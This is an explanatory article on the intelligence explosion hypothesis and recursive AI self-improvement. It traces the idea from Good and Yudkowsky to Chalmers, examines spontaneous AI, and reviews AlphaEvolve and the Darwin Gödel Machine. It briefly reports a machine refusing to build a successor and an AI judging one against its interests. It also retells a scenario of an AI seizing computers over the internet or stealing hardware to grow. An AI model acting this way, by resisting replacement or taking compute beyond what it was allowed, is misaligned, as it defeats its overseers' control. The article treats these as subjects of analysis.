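# The intelligence explosion: an existing AI that improves itself and takes up more and more computing power

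## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, escalating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The scenario usually starts with an existing AI that is good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version is better at research and improves the design again. Along the way, the system also acquires more computers to run on. After enough rounds, the result is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

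Mathematicians, philosophers and other writers developed the main versions of this idea between the late 1950s and about 2010, before any machine could do AI research. They therefore argued from general principles, and fairly briefly. Disagreements about the intelligence explosion today are often about a step that these writers covered in half a sentence.

### Good's "explosion"

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State, mostly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. IBM issued it in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Near the end of the printed version, Good imagined a machine, costing say $100 million, that was good enough at design that its owners could use it to design a better one. He wrote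 that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many superb ones. John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, had thought similarly about machines that build other machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that he believed a machine below some critical size can only make machines simpler than itself, while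 above that size the process "can become explosive". But he was writing about complexity, which he never managed to define exactly, rather than intelligence.

Good gave a more concrete plan in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it in subjects that included its own construction, and then setting it to work on "a far more economical and larger machine". That phrase combines two improvements, getting more intelligence out of the same equipment and adding more equipment. Good did not separate them, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. He used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had seen before, which is a lower standard than one might expect. He guessed that all of this would happen in 1978.

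The version that later writers quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's definition, is one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. With the steps numbered, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a far better designer than any person.
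3. People designed this machine. A better designer could therefore design a better machine than this one.
4. The better machine is a better designer still, so the step repeats.
5. There will therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good combined steps 3 and 4 in his remark that the machine "could design even better machines". He also assumed, without saying so, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Suppose the second machine is twice as good a designer as the first, but the third machine is ten times as hard to design as the second was. The third machine then takes five times as long to design. If the pattern continues, the machines keep getting better, but more and more slowly, and there is no explosion. For an explosion, the gain in design ability has to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work. Good took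 this for granted in 1965 and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Three years earlier he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

In the 1965 paper, Good famously called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to explain to people how they could control it. People who repeat the line often leave off the proviso. Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this a serious obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself instead, "by acquiring new equipment". So the idea of a machine that improves itself, rather than designing a successor, was there from early on, and in Good's version the machine did this by adding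 hardware.

### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made self-improvement central to the hypothesis. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". In the scenario he treated as the default, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops very advanced technology about as fast as physics allows. He thought improvement might be quick because an AI could improve itself, because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, and because an AI can add computing hardware, which a person cannot do to a brain.

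Yudkowsky advised designers to prepare for a "hard takeoff", which in that book meant reaching superintelligence in weeks or even hours. This was partly caution, like building a bridge to hold heavier trucks than one expects, but he also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. He advised designers to allow for the process starting in a system that was well below the human level and lacked general intelligence.

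Many programs tune themselves to get better at a task, but the improvement is recursive only when they also get better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, using a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A program that searches for a better neural network layout is only weakly self-improving, because its search procedure stays the same. In strong self-improvement, the procedure improves too. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on a website for AI safety research, also claims that ordinary self-improvement gives a linear succession of gains, while improving the ability to improve gives exponentially more at each step. That is a prediction about how the loop behaves and does not follow from the definition.

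In its broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI, with or without people taking part. Engineers who use one AI system to write the software for building the next are in such a loop, even though no program is rewriting itself. In this sense, a seed AI is the first system good enough at AI design to start the loop.

Human progress already feeds on itself, since scientists use old discoveries to make new ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that farming, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms of their neural circuits. An AI could use its gains to make the same kinds of changes to itself. According to a LessWrong summary of his December 2008 blog post *Recursive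 Self-Improvement*, he expected a process that is good at developing other processes to either flatline or "FOOM" when someone turns it on itself. "FOOM" was his word for a sudden run-up to superintelligence. He considered progress at anything like a human pace the least likely outcome.

### Chalmers's version

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

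1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers made the time limits deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He also attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a decision not to build the next machine, and a law against building it.

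Chalmers offered two arguments for premise 1. One is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it, simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Premise 2 depends on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, in which a program acquires an ability from data or experience, looks more promising, because researchers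 can improve the learning algorithm or let the learning run longer. Chalmers thought that people would either reach AI by an extendible method or soon find one with the help of the AI they had.

Premise 3 restates Good's argument as a proof by induction. AI1 is the first AI+ system, and AI0 is its creator, whether a person or a machine. AI1 is more intelligent than AI0 by some margin. Since AI0 was able to create AI1, AI1 should be able to create a system, AI2, that is more intelligent than anything AI0 could create, by a similar margin. The same reasoning gives AI3 and so on, until the series reaches superintelligence.

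The argument works only if extra intelligence brings enough extra design ability. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some sensible scale, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator. Under the thesis, the 10 percent gain never shrinks, so 49 generations are enough. Chalmers added that the thesis need not hold for all possible systems or forever, only for one type of system that people can build and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also said it was perhaps the most promising target for opponents.

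The proportionality thesis is close to the premise that Good left out, but it concerns only the size of each gain, not how long each gain takes. A series of 49 steps could therefore take a year or a millennium. To get "soon after", Chalmers also had to assume that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

All of this assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, which many researchers doubt, so Chalmers gave a second version that doesn't need the assumption. It starts with any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. Programming might be one. If another ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with programming, then both will explode together. Chalmers left open how closely the abilities go together. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle to an explosion.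 People might not want to build the successor, or might stop others from building it, or an AI+ might conclude that a successor was against its own interests.

### The story as people usually tell it

Unlike Chalmers's argument, the popular version of the hypothesis is a story, in which the AI also acquires more computing power, something his premises don't mention. *Intelligence explosion*, on the wiki of LessWrong, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, gives a common example of how this might happen. An AI of nearly human intelligence works out that molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, would benefit it most. Its first act of self-improvement is to gain access to other computers over the internet, so that it can search more widely and deeply for solutions. It then invents a general-purpose molecular assembler and has one built using manufacturing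 equipment connected to the internet. In the second act of self-improvement, the assemblers turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer. The AI goes through hundreds of alternative decision algorithms and better computing structures only after it has this enormous computing power, and this search takes it to superintelligence.

Without the nanotechnology, the story has two steps: the AI takes over other computers, then uses them to search for better designs for itself. This order is curious because the intelligence explosion is supposed to be about machines designing better machines, yet the AI starts by getting more machines of the existing kind. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario is less specific about the order. In it, the AI improves quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware, without having to wait for new chip factories. The Alignment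 Forum's entry on the intelligence explosion treats software improvement as the stereotypical case, but its definition also covers an AI that uses its abilities to seize all the computing power on the internet.

The hypothesis combines the claim that an AI gets smarter, in the sense that its design improves, with the claim that it gets more computing power. Either claim can be true without the other.

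An AI might find a much better learning algorithm and run it on the chips it already had, without buying more or breaking into other computers. If it could keep improving its algorithms this way at an accelerating pace, the result would be a software-only intelligence explosion.

An AI might instead get ten times as many computers and learn nothing about design. It could then run ten copies of itself, or perhaps think faster, and get more work done, but each copy would have the same abilities as the original. Chalmers similarly stipulated that greater speed with no other relevant change does not count as greater intelligence. Ten copies may still find a better design together that one copy would have missed. The hypothesis relies on this link between more computing power and self-improvement, and the link needs its own evidence.

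### Compute, training and inference

Modern terms make the two claims easier to distinguish. A modern AI system, or model, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on huge quantities of text or on practice tasks, measures how well it does, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

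Both take compute, short for computing power, which is measured either by the number of arithmetical operations performed or by the number of chips that perform them. An AI company uses training compute to make the final model, inference compute to run finished models, and experimental compute to test research ideas, often by training small trial models to see whether a change helps. The popular story does not specify which of these the captured computers would supply. This matters because running more copies of an existing model is a different job from training its successor.

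Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same result with half the compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it measures gains from better methods and more chips on a single scale.

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 chips and a current algorithmic efficiency of 1. A better training method doubles the efficiency. The developer can now make the same model with 500 chips, or use all 1,000 to make a model that would previously have taken 2,000. It could instead keep the old method and triple its chips, or adopt the new method and triple its chips.

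| Change | Chips | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Better method, same chips | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| More chips, same method | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Better method and more chips | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |

Good's "more economical" machine corresponds to the second row and his "larger" machine to the third. But effective compute is still an input. A model made with six times the effective compute is normally more capable, but there is no reason to expect it to be six times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean.

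### The loop, the explosion and the singularity

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three terms that are often confused: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process it might drive, and the singularity is the supposed end state.

AI could help build better AI, round after round, without causing an intelligence explosion, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last or take longer. Observing that AI helps build AI is therefore not enough to establish that progress is accelerating because of it.

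"Singularity" is the hardest of the three terms to define. Its use for human history goes back at least to a conversation between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, reported by Ulam in 1958, about how accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word into discussions of AI in 1983. Chalmers found three senses of it. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict, mathematical sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers himself used the word in a moderate sense, for Good's explosion, and *The Singularity: A Reply* treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for one thing. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary defines it differently, as the transition that begins when technology creates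 greater-than-human intelligence, whether what follows is fast or slow.

To keep it distinct from an intelligence explosion, a technological singularity is best defined loosely, as a predicted point at which technical change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. An explosion might lead to that point, or it might run into some limit and level off first. The world might also reach that point, or come near it, without an explosion. Yudkowsky's example of this was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains as workers. Hanson concluded that such an economy would double in size every few months or so, although his model contains no mind smarter than a human and none that designs a smarter one.

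## An AI that improves itself and an AI that appears by itself

The intelligence explosion concerns what happens once a capable AI exists, whatever its origin. People often confuse it with spontaneous appearance, the idea that the first capable AI might come into being without anyone building it, for example when a computer network grows so large that it "wakes up". An AI might or might not set off an intelligence explosion, whether people built it or it appeared by itself.

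In the usual hypothesis, people build an AI and it then improves itself explosively. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI are both examples.

People might also build a capable AI and get no explosion. Yudkowsky described such a scenario in 2013 and called it the "intelligence fizzle". In it, engineers build AIs as clever as John von Neumann, but earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. A million of these AIs accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so going from one AI to ten adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The AIs are not worth what they cost, and life carries on much as before.

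Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has an AI that nobody planned, but no intelligence explosion. The authorities on the Moon keep connecting more hardware to the computer that runs their colony, until it has more artificial neurons than a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. The computer, known as Mike, develops a taste for jokes and helps plan a revolution, but it never designs a more intelligent successor.

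The remaining combination is an unplanned AI that sets off an explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that a large network might develop greater than human intelligence on its own, and that any such intelligence would probably create still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the last.

Arguments that an AI won't appear by itself therefore don't count against an intelligence explosion. Someone can think it absurd that the internet might become an AI by itself and still expect an AI that people built to improve itself very quickly.

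### The network that wakes up

The idea of a network that wakes up comes from science fiction. John Markoff's New York Times article *The Coming Superbrain* (2009) traces it back at least as far as "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story Arthur C. Clarke published in the 1960s. In the story, the world's telephone network becomes so interconnected that it starts to behave like a newborn baby, and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has named the story as an inspiration, according to History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*.

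Clarke and Heinlein both explained the awakening by saying that a machine with as many switches as a brain has neurons will begin to think. Neither explained how the switches would get connected in the right way.

Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, is probably the most famous example of an AI that appears by itself, but it fits the idea less well than people tend to remember. The US military deliberately builds Skynet to control its weapons, though nobody plans for it to become self-aware and turn on people.

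Vinge's essay, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA, took the idea out of fiction. It lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

1. People develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The links between computers and people become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
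4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

An entity like the one in item 2 would be unplanned, but much of its intelligence would come from the network's users, who are already intelligent. Later in the essay, Vinge put networks under "intelligence amplification", meaning technology that makes people more capable, and described the internet as a combined human and machine tool with millions of human minds in it. He already saw a kind of "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, because its members helped one another keep their computers running.

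Vinge did not explain how a network of machines alone could become intelligent just by growing. He expected writing the software for a human-level machine to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only some time after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

### What an explosion needs to get started

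Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an explosion could start from a system much less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. The first system has to be good at designing AI, but it could be bad at other things, such as charming people.

To estimate how good it has to be, Yudkowsky compared natural selection with human engineers. Natural selection is a very unintelligent designer that keeps whichever random variations survive and reproduce. It still produced human beings, after a search through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, according to a rough estimate he cited from the computer scientist Eric Baum. Human engineers are far more intelligent designers, but they had tried far fewer designs, and some sixty years of AI research had not set off an explosion.

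An AI could fall between a computer scientist and natural selection, with less insight than the scientist but many more attempts, and with fewer but better chosen attempts than natural selection. It could also use each improvement straight away in its search for the next one. Natural selection could not do this after it produced *Homo erectus*, because it had no way to use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations.

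Yudkowsky put the lower limit above the tools that programmers already had. An optimizing compiler, for example, turns source code into efficient machine code, but running one on itself repeatedly does not lead to an intelligence explosion. His upper limit was a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with von Neumann's ability that explores computer science in more depth and more directions at once than any earlier AI designer. If that AI could not build something better than itself, neither could people. He guessed that the true threshold was somewhere in the middle, but said this was mostly from ignorance.

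He also allowed that the threshold might be close to the top. A mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Similarly, an AI might contribute very little to its own improvement until it could do real computer science, and human engineers would have to make all the progress up to that point. But even the lowest threshold in this range requires a program that can already search for better AI designs.

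### What spontaneous appearance needs

An AI could appear by itself only if some process selected for intelligence without anyone having set it up. Almost all ways of connecting a billion switches do nothing useful, so reaching one of the rare arrangements that can think requires trying a great many and keeping the ones that come closer. Natural selection does this for living things, and training does it for modern AI models. A telephone network has no equivalent process. Engineers add equipment to carry more calls and repair the network if it behaves oddly, so odd behavior has little chance to accumulate.

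The best reply is that natural selection can begin by itself. Nobody set it up on the early Earth, and it eventually produced human intelligence. It needs only things that copy themselves, with occasional changes that affect how well they copy. If self-copying programs could arise by accident among other programs, natural selection could begin inside a computer.

### Self-copying programs from random code

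Self-copying programs can arise from random code, at least in the laboratory. The computer scientist John Koza found that a random search could produce them, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In Tierra, a well-known early experiment, the biologist Thomas Ray instead wrote the first self-copying program himself and then let it evolve.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their main programming language was a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were valid instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as a single program for a limited number of steps. It then cut the result in half and returned both halves to the pool. Some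 of the instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers did not give the programs a goal or score them.

Self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. When such a program overwrites its partner, there are two copies, and each can overwrite another program, so the copies spread fast.

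Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Luck in the starting programs did not explain how they arose, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 epochs. Random mutations were not essential, since takeovers were about as common without them.

Two years later, some of the same researchers found a simpler explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could spot a self-copying program when it first appeared, before it had spread. They then compared the original system with plain random guessing:

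| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further adjustment | 94,000 |

Random guessing with a suitable mix of bytes was therefore much faster than letting the programs interact. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction "is not an unusually powerful search operator", although self-copying programs still cannot spread without it.

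Random guessing works here because the part of a program that does the copying can be very short, just four bytes in one version of the language. Four particular bytes come up in a particular position about once in 4 billion random tries, but the actual odds are better because the code can sit almost anywhere in the string and more than one sequence works.

Longer self-copying programs quickly become too hard to find by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copying program they could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. No self-copying program appeared by itself in either version, even after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, random guessing would take about 10⁶⁰ tries. The real number is smaller because some of the bytes can vary, but even a trillion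 trillion times fewer tries would still be far too many.

Nobody knows how long a generally intelligent program would have to be. For comparison, the human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used this figure in estimating the computation needed for "transformative" AI.

Selection built up the human genome in stages rather than all at once by chance, and selection also begins in these experiments as soon as self-copying programs exist. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, early self-copying programs gave way to ones that copied more reliably. But these programs survive by copying well, and nothing in their surroundings favors other kinds of problem solving. In Avida, a system similar to Tierra, programs also do other computations, though the researchers give them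 extra running time for doing so. The experiments show that selection can start without anyone planning it, but they give much less reason to think that it would then lead to intelligence.

### How much search evolution used

Biological evolution did get from self-copying to intelligence, which raises the question of how much computation it would take to repeat that.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, used the number of neurons in the world to estimate the computing power needed to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple computer model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second, and the simulation must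 run a billion times faster than real time. The total is then 10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹, or 10³⁷ operations per second for a year.

Their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail the neuron model includes. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they thought even another century of steady improvement in chips would not close the gap.

Cotra estimated the total number of operations instead. She assumed that a typical animal in evolutionary history was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at a time, together they performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is about 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range comes to between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over a full year. Cotra's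 estimate falls within that range, but mainly because the range is so wide.

Both figures cover only the activity of nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a simulation would also have to include the animals' environment, which could take far more computing power. Shulman and Bostrom had also considered this, but thought a simple artificial environment designed to favor intelligence would probably work better than a copy of nature.

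Much of evolution had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could also save computation by leaving that out. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would come to a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. For some abilities, deliberate training has needed far less search than evolution did. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, took less computation than all the animals in the world perform in one second.

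These reductions in computation make it more plausible that people can build an intelligent machine, but not that one could appear by itself, because they all depend on someone choosing the goal and designing the tests. An unplanned process would need something closer to the full amount. A network of ten million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second and all somehow devoted to an accidental replay of evolution, would take about 300 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

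Even as much computation as evolution used might not be enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. Evolution on Earth may therefore have been extraordinarily lucky, and if it was, a second run with the same amount of computation would almost certainly fail. They thought the biological record ruled out many specific reasons why intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not extreme difficulty in general.

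None of this makes it impossible for an AI to appear by itself. Some shortcut might exist that evolution never found, but no known process in ordinary computer networks would search for it.

### Surprises in systems that people built

Modern AI regularly surprises the people who make it, and some of these surprises can look like something appearing by itself. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, just to predict the next piece of text, but it could also do simple arithmetic and translate between languages. Nobody had written an arithmetic program or trained the model specifically to translate.

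This happens because training selects for whatever helps with the task. A model that can add makes better predictions about text that contains sums. Cotra described a view in which such learning is very widespread, with prediction leading a model to form useful concepts that carry over to many other skills. Evolution similarly selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced humans, who can do calculus. But people set up GPT-3's selection process, chose its data and paid for its computation.

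One could reasonably call an ability like this spontaneous because nobody asked for it, but it is a new ability in an existing AI. It is not evidence that a network without any such training would become intelligent.

An intelligence explosion could also start by accident. Suppose a company uses an AI model to make its training software more efficient, to save money. It trains the next model with the better software, and that model turns out to be better at improving the software. The company might repeat this cycle several times before anyone noticed that progress was speeding up. Vinge expected a surprise of this sort, and imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

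Yudkowsky tried to estimate how likely an accident like this is. He imagined a frontier of the best combinations so far of intelligence and amount of search. AI researchers keep crossing it, and each time they might happen on a design that sets off an explosion. None had done so yet, so he applied Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event when one knows only how often it has happened before. If there have been 20 crossings without an explosion, the rule gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will set one off. The chance of at least one explosion in the next 20 crossings is 20 in 41, or almost half.

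This is a weak argument, because the rule assumes that nobody knows anything else about the subject. It would give the same numbers for the chance that the internet will wake up, if each doubling in its size counted as a try. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how they work. AI researchers are deliberately making systems that are better at programming and research, the abilities an explosion needs, while the people who extend the internet are trying to move data.

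Even an accidental intelligence explosion would begin with an AI that people had built. It would have owners, a training record and computers to run on. Its developers could test how good it was at AI research before using it to help make the next model. If a mind instead arose unplanned somewhere in a worldwide network, nobody would know which system to test.

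## How one round of improvement works

One round of the loop starts with an AI system and ends with a better one, which then helps with the next round. People, AI systems or both together have to think of a change, try it out, decide whether it helped and build it into the system.

### The six steps

Suppose a company wants to train its next model with less compute. The work goes roughly like this:

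| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | A goal, knowledge of the current system, earlier results | An idea specific enough to test | The idea is useless, or much like the last ten |
| Write the code | The idea and the existing software | A program that tries the idea | Because of a bug, the program tests something else |
| Run experiments | The program, data, experimental compute | Measurements, often from small trial models | An effect in a small model disappears in a large one |
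| Judge the results | The measurements and a standard for "better" | A decision to keep or drop the change | The standard is wrong, or luck looks like progress |
| Build the new version | The changes that passed, and often data and training compute | An updated system | Changes that worked separately interfere with each other |
| Put it to work | The updated system | Help with the next round | The system is better, but not at AI research |

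In the last step, the company uses the improvements from this round in the next one. A new model that is better at writing poems but no better at programming or research is a better product, but it won't make the next round faster. A training method that needs less compute does help the next round, because the company can use the compute it saves to run more experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) describes how far AI had taken over these steps at the company, which makes the Claude models. Engineers still gave Claude a goal but no longer had to supply the method. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also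 made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

Claude was also good at running experiments toward a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The program must pass the same correctness checks as before. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't predict the speedup of a real training run.

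Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The results show that the models were improving, but not that they chose better than researchers in general.

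In another project, Claude agents did most of a round by themselves. An agent is a model with software that lets it act on its own, for example by running programs and using the results. The agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

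Speeding up some steps moves the bottleneck to others. Suppose a round takes ten days, one of which goes to human review. If AI makes everything else instantaneous, the round still takes a day, so it is at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. This is already happening at Anthropic, where staff have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

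Two systems from 2025 automated most of a round for problems where a program can score the answer. One was Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code, and a program that scores new versions. Language models then suggest changes. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new version and keeps a varied set of the best ones as starting points for further changes.

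Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, 23 percent faster. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1 percent. Optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

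The cut was only 1 percent because the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. A company would need about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent to halve its training time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to an AI that edits itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change helps. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

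The experiment started with a single coding agent, which consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picked an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few descendants. This agent analyzed the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The program then tested the modified agent and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

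After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and begun to try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

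These scores are now out of date, since newer models have nearly solved SWE-bench, but two comparisons from the experiment are still useful. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. The improved agents were therefore better at improving agents, which is what makes the self-improvement recursive. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest version, so a single bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents.

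But the model inside the agents never changed, and neither did the program that picked and tested them. The new tools also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 percent in the original agent and 59.5 percent in the best one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23 to 33 percent.

### Which parts AI can improve

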